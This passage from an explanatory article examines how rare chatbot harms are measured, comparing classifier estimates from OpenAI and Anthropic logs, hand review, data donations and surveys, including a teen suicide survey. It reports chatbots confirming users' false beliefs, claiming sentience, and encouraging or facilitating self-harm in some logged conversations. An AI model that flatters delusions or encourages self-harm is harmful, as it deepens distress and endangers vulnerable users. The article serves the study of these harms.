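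Sharma and colleagues say their actualised figures are probably lower bounds, because people may not notice the distortion or may not return to the chat to mention it. This is plausible, but a count is a lower bound only if the counted cases are real, as with volunteered reports. The researchers tested the classifiers for actualised distortion on only a few examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many obvious mistakes when they searched a larger dataset. This makes a very high false-positive rate unlikely, but a rate of 0.02% would be hard to notice and would account for about two fifths of the 0.048%.

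### When most flags are wrong

Classifiers have the same problem with rare events as survey questions do. Suppose that 500 of a million conversations (0.05%) contain a certain harm. A classifier with a sensitivity of 80% flags 400 of them. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the other 999,500. In total, it flags 0.14% of the conversations, almost three times the true share, and about 71% of its flags are wrong.

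Making the classifier stricter or looser changes the result dramatically. The figures for the strict and loose settings are also invented:

| Setting | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 0.01% | 200 | 100 | 0.03% |
| Middle | 80% | 0.1% | 400 | 1,000 | 0.14% |
| Loose | 95% | 0.5% | 475 | 5,000 | 0.55% |

OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote to its estimates. It describes a trade-off between precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, another word for sensitivity, and says that useful recall requires tolerating some false positives. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI also warns in the announcement that small differences in measurement can significantly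 affect the reported numbers. But it doesn't say there how it balanced precision and recall, so the true shares could be well above or well below the published ones.

Anthropic's study includes more information about errors, though not enough to correct its results. A person rated 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. These matched the classifier's exactly in 74% of cases and were within one level in 96%. The rate of severe cases could still be far off, because moderate and severe are one level apart. For reality distortion, about 6,000 conversations were rated moderate and 1,140 severe. If 600 of the severe ones should have been moderate, correcting them would cut the severe rate by more than half, though all 600 errors would count as agreement within one level.

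A test on 50 conversations is also too small to show that a classifier's false-positive rate is tiny. If a classifier makes no mistakes on n randomly chosen non-cases, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which is 6% for 50 conversations. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would require checking about 30,000 non-cases without finding a mistake.

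The results contained some visible errors. Many conversations flagged for one of the four circumstances, treating the chatbot as an authority, showed the reverse, with users telling Claude to call them "Master". One group of conversations flagged for moderate vulnerability consisted of long role-plays about fictional characters in crisis, and it was unclear whether the users themselves were in distress. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. The confidence interval for actualised reality distortion, 0.045% to 0.052%, covers only sampling error.

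### Correcting the count by hand

A company can correct a classifier's estimate by having people read a random sample of the conversations it flagged and another random sample of those it didn't. The two samples give the two parts of the true share:

true share = share flagged × share of flagged that are cases + share unflagged × share of unflagged that are cases

In the example, reviewers would find that about 28.6% of flagged conversations are real cases. If they also read 10,000 of the unflagged conversations, they would find one missed case on average, a rate of 0.01%. The corrected estimate is 0.14% × 28.6% + 99.86% × 0.01%, which comes to 0.05%.

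This is safer than borrowing error rates from another dataset, because the errors come from the same conversations as the estimate.

Finding the cases that the classifier missed takes the most work. Reviewers who read 10,000 unflagged conversations could easily find none or three instead of one, and the estimate would then be 0.04% or 0.07%. The company can reduce this uncertainty by reading more of the conversations that the classifier almost flagged, where missed cases are more likely, and giving each one less weight to make up for its higher chance of selection. It still has to read some of the rest, because the classifier may give a very low score to an unfamiliar kind of case.

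Reading only flagged conversations would reveal false alarms but not missed cases. For example, ChatGPT can alert a contact chosen by the user if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm, and IT Brief UK reports that trained reviewers assess every case before an alert goes out. OpenAI could use their decisions to estimate how often its flags are right, but not how many people in danger it never flagged.

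Sharma and colleagues looked for cases missed by their first, cheaper model. They ran the full classifier on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, and found that the first model would have discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe signs. If it discarded the same share of severe cases in the main sample, the 0.076% should be about 0.086%. But this check can't detect conversations that both models misclassified.

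Privacy makes it difficult to check conversations by hand. Anthropic's staff did not read the 1.5 million conversations, and the human labels came from conversations that users had rated. A company could ask a random sample of users for permission to read their chats, but people with the most sensitive conversations might be the most likely to refuse, which would bring back the nonresponse problem that using logs was supposed to avoid.

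### People and events missing from the logs

A provider's logs cover only its own users. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary substantially between chatbots, because the models behave differently and attract different people. To show the scale of the problem, they apply Claude's rate to a hypothetical larger service with 100 million conversations a day, and calculate that about 76,000 of those would have severe potential for reality distortion. This figure isn't an estimate for ChatGPT or for a companion app.

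Some conversations disappear before researchers can analyse them, and researchers exclude others. OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, for example, excluded deleted chats. If people in a crisis are more likely to delete their chats, estimates of how common these conversations are will be too low. If 0.25% of users had a conversation about a crisis in a given week and 40% of them deleted it, the remaining logs would show such conversations for only 0.15% of users.

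The number of accounts can also differ from the number of people. Someone may use one account for work and another for private conversations, while a couple may share one. If everyone had two accounts and discussed their troubles on only one of them, the share of accounts showing distress would be half the share of people showing it. Someone who opened a new account after every ban would be counted several times.

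Analysing conversations one at a time can miss harm that builds up gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request may look harmless until someone reads it alongside an earlier chat. Anthropic's study treated each conversation separately, which also affects its margins of error, because several conversations from one person provide less information than the same number from different people.

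The most serious harms usually happen away from the chatbot. A user may stop taking medication, be hospitalized or lose a job without telling the chatbot. After a suicide the messages stop, as they do when someone loses interest in the product. Researchers would have to link logs to medical or death records, or interview users and their families, to count these outcomes.

### Distress that the chatbot did not cause

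OpenAI's figures would be above zero even if ChatGPT had never harmed anyone. Platformer cites an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Some of them would tell a chatbot about these thoughts no matter how it replied. A chatbot that responds well may have a higher rate of conversations with distressed people, because they come back to it when they are in trouble.

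The figures also don't show how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI says an update reduced replies that fell short of its standards on suicide and self-harm by about 65%, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. In a test of more than 1,000 conversations, the updated model's replies met the standards 91% of the time. But OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty, so the remaining 9% can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million users ChatGPT fails each week.

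Anthropic's measure is more informative about the chatbot's role, since reality distortion requires the chatbot to confirm or supply something false. Even so, the most common pattern was agreement with beliefs that users already held. To find out how much Claude strengthened those beliefs, researchers would need to compare these users with similar people who received more sceptical replies. An experiment could do this by randomly assigning users to different versions of a chatbot and following them afterwards.

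### Why user ratings can miss harm

A company may miss harmful conversations if it looks only at those that users disliked. Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, conversations rated moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

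Users also rated conversations with actualised reality distortion above average, which fits the finding that most of these users still believed what Claude had told them. Ratings were well below average for actualised distortion of moral judgements and actions, but this is partly because the classifier counts regret as a sign of such distortion. Complaints can therefore help a company find people who regret following a chatbot's advice, but will miss many who are still deceived.

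OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that it used AI judges to review millions of conversations, and that users appeared unable to notice some of the problems the judges identified. Detecting such problems is an advantage over surveys, though people still need to check whether the judges are right.

Rated conversations are also a poor guide to trends. In Anthropic's data, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, including within the riskiest topics. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. As Claude improved, fewer people may have complained about simple failures, which would have made personal conversations a larger share of the total. Users may also have become more willing to confide in it. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

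### Who controls the data

A company can count only the harms it looks for. When some users were already having disturbing conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The lack of a figure from that period is therefore not evidence of how common such conversations were.

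Companies also choose the definitions and decide what to publish, and they have a stake in the results. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* reports that a court has combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California. This doesn't make OpenAI's estimates false, and both companies have published findings that reflect badly on their products. Anthropic has also released its definitions and classifier instructions, so other companies could apply them to their own logs. But independent researchers can't rerun either company's analysis without access to the conversations.

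Changing definitions make trends hard to follow. OpenAI warned in 2025 that later measurements might not be comparable with its first ones, and its May 2026 update on sensitive conversations contained no new prevalence figures. In August 2026, Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the October 2025 rate of 0.15%, which gave 1.35 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent among 900 million weekly users. The increase from 1.2 million comes entirely from user growth, because the calculation assumes a constant rate.

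OpenAI has since begun to release other kinds of data. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reports that the company published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in autumn 2026. OpenAI also made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of that year, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that it gave no baseline. The number could rise because more users made threats or because OpenAI became more willing to call the police. Regular reports are due from early 2027, and they would be much more informative if they also gave the number of cases reviewed and any changes to the rules for referring them.

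## Self-reports and logs compared directly

Among teenage chatbot users in the United States, 13.0% told Hinduja and Patchin that a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts. In OpenAI's logs, 0.15% of users in a given week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These figures describe different people, so the gap could come from false answers, classifier mistakes or real differences. A few studies avoid this problem by comparing self-reports and logs from the same people. None of them measures a rare harm in a representative sample, but they show how much self-reports and logs can differ on easier questions.

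### Phone use before ChatGPT

Psychologists who study phones and social media have already compared self-reports with logs. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) combined 106 results from such studies, mostly of phone use, in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*. The average correlation between reported and logged amounts of use was 0.38, so people's answers accounted for only about 14% (0.38 squared) of the variation in their logged use. Questionnaires about problematic use, such as excessive use, had a correlation of 0.25 with the logs, which corresponds to about 6%.

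A correlation shows whether the people who report the most phone use also use their phones the most. It would be perfect even if everyone reported twice their real use, so Parry and colleagues also compared averages. The average self-report was within 5% of the logged average in only three of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so researchers can't apply a standard correction.

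The 0.25 is weaker evidence than it looks that people answered wrongly, because someone who feels unable to put their phone down may be right about that even if they use it for only two hours a day. The results also don't transfer easily to chatbot harms, because people find frequent, routine behaviour especially hard to recall, and a chatbot encouraging suicide is neither frequent nor routine for most users.

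Parry and colleagues cite a study in which the size of people's errors in estimating their use was related to their well-being. If unhappy people overestimate their use more than happy people do, a survey will show a link between heavy use and unhappiness even if there is no real connection. Logs have errors too, since some tracking tools count an app running in the background as active use.

### What people remember asking a chatbot

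*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an experiment at Middlebury College in the United States. Some students received a ChatGPT account for a learning task of up to 35 minutes, and about a week later they answered questions about how they had used AI. The percentages are shares of all students in this group, including those who didn't use the account:

| Use | ChatGPT logs | Students' answers |
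|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 56% | 46% |
| Drafting text | 29% | 17% |
| Editing text | 23% | 14% |

The students' answers gave totals that were about 18% too low for explanations but about 41% too low for drafting. The students were allowed to use AI, so they had no punishment to fear, though some may still have been embarrassed that ChatGPT wrote part of their work. Others may not have counted a single request for a paragraph as drafting, whereas a language model sorting the logs would have.

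In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied more personal uses. They asked 52 ChatGPT or Claude users to rank how often they had used AI in various roles, such as making a decision for them or laying out their options. A language model then sorted 140,834 of their messages into eight such roles. Only 12 of the 52 users had ranked their most frequent role first, while random guessing would be expected to produce six or seven correct answers.

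Participants' errors were systematic. They ranked decision-making by the chatbot third, though it came first in the logs, and they overestimated how often they had asked for help in thinking a question through. The results were the same when Cheng and colleagues used only messages from the past six months, the period they had asked about. Some of the disagreement between self-reports and logs may come from the categories, since the classifier matched one human annotator on only 72% of a test set and another on 74%. Afterwards, 92% of participants agreed that the analysis described their use accurately. This gives the classifier some support, though people may readily accept a plausible description of themselves.

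### Three figures for companionship

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Of these, 237 also donated chat logs. The study measured companionship in three ways:

| Measure | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chose companionship as their main use from a list | 1,131 | 11.8% |
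| Described the relationship in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" | 1,131 | 51.0% |
| Had at least one companionship conversation in their donated logs | 237 | 92.9% |

The first two figures, 12% and 51%, are both self-reports from the same people, so 39 of the 81 percentage points between the lowest figure and the highest, 93%, are a difference between two self-reports. The figures therefore don't show that 12% of users admit to something that 93% of them do.

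The first question allowed only one answer, so someone who mainly wanted entertainment but also had a chatbot boyfriend could not report that relationship. The second asked people to describe the relationship in a few keywords and, according to the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, gave the examples "friend, system, partner, tool". Two of the four count as companionship and none suggests entertainment, which probably raised the 51.0%. Conversely, the published percentages imply that about 18% of people who chose companionship as their main use did not describe the relationship in words that count as companionship.

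The third measure is much easier to meet, because a donor needed only one companionship conversation, and donors contributed about 20 conversations each on average. Even if only one in eight conversations had involved companionship, about 93% of people with 20 conversations would have had at least one by chance.

Companionship themes were far more common than that in the donated conversations. The most frequent, emotional and social support, appeared in 80.3% of them. But the category seems to include fiction. In one of the supplement's examples, the user asks "a wise and experienced being" for the strength to carry on a legacy during a conflict, which sounds like a fantasy story. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some companion-like conversations are role-play.

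Differences in definition could explain the whole gap. All three figures would be correct if about 12% of users mainly wanted companionship, half saw the chatbot partly as a friend or partner, and nearly all had at some point had an affectionate or supportive conversation. To find out whether people underreport companionship, researchers would have to ask users whether they had ever had such a conversation and check their answers against their complete logs.

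The three measures agree better on well-being. By each measure, people who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being, after adjustment for how intensively they used them. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) raises the possibility that companion chatbots lower well-being, but a survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish this from unhappy people seeking them out.

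### Who donates their logs

Zhang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both relied on data donation, in which users export their own logs and give them to researchers. Donors wrote most of the messages before hearing of the study, so they had little reason to tailor them to researchers. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, used people's right under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. They collected 138,231 conversations from 300 ChatGPT users in the United States and four European countries.

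Most people who could donate do not. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) draws its participants from an earlier donation study, which gives a third donation rate to set beside the other two:

| Study | Eligible people | Donors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,417 | 237 | 17% |
| Earlier study of ChatGPT histories | 2,884 | 767 | 27% |
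| Cheng and colleagues | 139 | 52 | 37% |

All of these people came from Prolific, a paid survey platform, and had already passed a screening. Karnam and colleagues also recruited there and accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. This requirement suits a study of how habits change, but it excludes everyone who tried a chatbot a few times and stopped.

Researchers can compare donors with non-donors when both have completed a survey. Among the Character.AI users, those with lower well-being were more likely to donate their logs, as were those who confided more in chatbots. Distress may therefore be overrepresented among the donors. But donors also chose which conversations to share and could remove sensitive passages, so the worst moments may be missing. The supplement's text states that donors were heavier users, but the regression it cites shows the opposite.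 Zhang and colleagues adjusted their regressions for who donated, but the 92.9% is an unadjusted share of donors.

Even with both self-reports and logs, researchers can easily end up comparing a share of people with a share of conversations. In the survey by Karnam and colleagues, 45% of participants listed getting medical advice as one of their main purposes for using ChatGPT. Health was the most common topic in the logs, but it made up only 10.1% of conversations. Both figures could easily be right. If only those 45% discussed health, and everyone used ChatGPT equally often, health would take up about 22% of that group's conversations.

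Donated collections are also too small to measure rare harms. If 1% of users had experienced a harm, a random sample of 300 donors would include three of them on average, and one such sample in 20 would include none.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI can study ChatGPT conversations without asking users to donate them. Its researchers worked with the MIT Media Lab on Phang, Lampe and colleagues' *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which analysed over 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users about how they saw ChatGPT. The subject was affective use, defined by the MIT Media Lab as use that involves emotional engagement. A small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations.

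This concentration makes it hard to convert shares of conversations into shares of people. Suppose 1,000 people have 10,000 conversations in a week, and 100 of the conversations (1%) are highly emotional. If 100 people have one each, 10% of users are affected. If five people have 20 each, only 0.5% are. A survey of 200 random users would find about 20 affected people in the first case and about one in the second, although the share of conversations is the same.

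Phang and colleagues also ran a trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT under different conditions for 28 days. Researchers can measure use from logs in such a trial, but they have to rely on participants' self-reports to learn how they felt. The effect of talking to ChatGPT by voice varied with people's initial emotional state and how long they used it. The researchers randomly assigned the conditions but not the hours of use, so any link between heavy use and poor well-being could run in either direction.

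### Logs from people who reported harm

The studies so far concern everyday use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to checking reports of serious harm against logs. The researchers obtained 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Many of the participants came through the Human Line Project. A language model coded the messages for 28 features, such as delusional thinking by the user or the chatbot claiming to be sentient.

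The logs confirmed much of what such people say about chatbots. In all but one of the 19, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot often acknowledged their pain, but in 9.9% of cases it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. These exchanges happened, whatever their effect, and journalists had also investigated the life events described in some participants' logs.

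The study can't show how often a report of harm is accurate, because Moore and colleagues excluded logs with no evidence of delusions, which made sense for a study of delusional conversations. If 30 people had sent in readable logs and 11 of those logs had shown nothing unusual, more than a third of the reports would have lacked support, but the final sample would still have been 19 logs, all containing delusions. The number of logs excluded for this reason would be more useful for judging self-reports than anything in the 19 logs.

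The logs also could not show whether the participants had a psychiatric illness, whether it began before they used the chatbot, or whether they would have become ill without the chatbot. The researchers had few official diagnoses or records of what happened afterwards, and many logs did not cover a person's whole history with chatbots.

Two of the researchers read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, because these topics are sensitive. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts (85%) but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts (62%). Among ordinary users, who express such thoughts less often, a larger share of flags would probably be wrong. Moore and colleagues had set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, so the model may also have missed some relevant messages, which nobody would then have read.

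The 69 messages make up 0.018% of the total. OpenAI's figure for all ChatGPT messages, 0.05%, is almost three times as high, but the definitions and thresholds differ, so the 19 people weren't necessarily less suicidal than the average user. One of them died by suicide, which shows that a fatal crisis can occur even when such messages are a very small share of the total.

### Whether therapy is the most common use

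Two well-known sources from 2025 seem to contradict each other on how people use AI. In the *Harvard Business Review* article *How People Are Really Using Gen AI in 2025*, Marc Zao-Sanders ranked therapy and companionship first, based on examples he collected mainly from online forums such as Reddit. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use, published a few months later, found that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection.

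Other sources add to the confusion. Moore and colleagues cite surveys in which 24% of American adults had used chatbots for mental health and 8% of British adults used AI for emotional purposes every week. They also cite Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude involve emotional support, advice or companionship. Each figure has a different unit or period:

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
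|---|---|---|
| Zao-Sanders | First place | Kinds of use, ranked from online examples |
| American survey | 24% | Adults who have used chatbots for mental health |
| British survey | 8% | Adults who use AI for emotional purposes in a week |
| Anthropic | 2.9% | Conversations with Claude |
| OpenAI | 1.9% | Messages to ChatGPT |

A use's rank doesn't show what share of all chatbot use it accounts for, and it depends on how finely someone divides the other uses. If therapy and companionship form one category while writing is split into emails, essays, job applications and reports, therapy and companionship can come first even though people use chatbots for writing far more often. Forum users also have more reason to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that shortened an email.

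The 1.9% measures only the share of messages that are about relationships or personal reflection. According to OpenAI's study, about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, or about 26 each. At 1.9%, that is roughly one such message a week for every two users. If the people who sent these messages sent five a week each, they would make up about 10% of users, and if they sent 50, about 1%. Both the OpenAI figure and the British survey are therefore compatible with a tenth of users seeking personal advice each week.

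The OpenAI study sorted each message by topic and had a separate category for health and self-care, so a question about sleeping badly because of anxiety might not count towards the 1.9%. The study also covered only ChatGPT, leaving out companion apps, where the share would be much higher.

Besides deleted chats, OpenAI excluded users who said they were under 18 and users who had opted out of having their chats used for training. All three exclusions could lower the figure, but they are unlikely to explain the difference from the ranking. If a fifth of all messages were excluded and 10% of those were personal, including them would raise the overall share from 1.9% to 3.5%. For the share to reach 10%, about 42% of the excluded messages would have to be personal. Because of the age exclusion, the 1.9% can't be used to estimate the share for teenagers.

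### From 0.15% a week to 13.0% of teenagers

The figures for suicidal thoughts are harder to reconcile, because more than the unit differs. The survey's 13.0% is about 87 times OpenAI's 0.15%.

The period explains part of this. OpenAI counted users in a single week, while the survey probably covered all the time that teenagers had been using chatbots. With a constant user base, OpenAI's share for a whole year lies between 0.15% (the same people every week) and 7.8% (always different people). For cases in between,

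share over a year = 52 × 0.15% / average number of weeks in which an affected user shows signs

If the average is four weeks, the result is about 2%. Even if nobody were counted twice, reaching 13.0% would take 87 weeks, and suicidal crises often last longer than a week or return.

Several other differences remain:

| | Teenagers' survey | OpenAI's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Americans aged 13 to 17 who had ever used a chatbot | ChatGPT users of all ages and countries who were active that week |
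| Event | A chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts | The user showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent |
| Product | Any conversational chatbot | ChatGPT |
| Who decided | The teenager | A classifier |

The most important difference is that the two sources count different events, and neither group of users contains the other. A user who describes a suicide plan and gets a caring reply with a helpline number counts in OpenAI's figure but should answer no in the survey. A teenager who receives an encouraging reply during a horror story, or after a vague remark about feeling worthless, could truthfully answer yes without having shown any sign of planning suicide.

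Nobody knows the size of these differences, but invented values show how they combine:

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weekly figure | None | 0.15% |
| From a week to a year | Affected users show signs in four weeks on average | 2.0% |
| From all users to American teenagers | Signs are three times as common | 5.9% |
| Cases the classifier missed | It finds half of affected users and flags nobody wrongly | 11.7% |
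| From showing signs to receiving encouragement | This happens to one in five | 2.3% |
| Role-play, vaguer remarks and other chatbots | They double the total | 4.7% |

If 4.7% of teenage users had received such encouragement, nine in ten of them reported it, and about 9% of the others falsely said yes, the survey would produce a rate of 13.0%. Roughly two thirds of the yes answers would be false.

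Changing a single assumption can change the result a lot, even when neither the old value nor the new one is absurd. If half of the users who showed signs received encouragement, instead of one in five, the figure in the last row would be 11.7%, and a false-positive rate of about 3% would be enough. If affected users showed signs in 20 weeks of the year instead of four, the figure would be 0.9%, and over 90% of the yes answers would have to be false.

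The 0.15% therefore does not refute the teenagers' reports, and the factor of 87 does not measure how much they exaggerated. OpenAI's figure does not support the 13.0% either, since it fits a true share of 1% about as well as one of 12%. The two figures do conflict if the encouragement all came from ChatGPT within a single year, followed explicit signs of suicidal planning that the classifier caught, and was no more common among teenagers than among other users. In that case the true share could not exceed 7.8%, and the survey's figure would have to be too high.

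OpenAI could replace several of the assumptions with data by publishing the share of users aged 13 to 17 who show signs of suicidal thoughts over a whole year, and how often ChatGPT's replies encourage those thoughts. Researchers could also test Hinduja and Patchin's question more directly by asking teenagers whether a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts and, if so, which one and when. With parents' consent, they could then invite everyone who said yes, and a random sample of those who said no, to donate their chatbot conversations.
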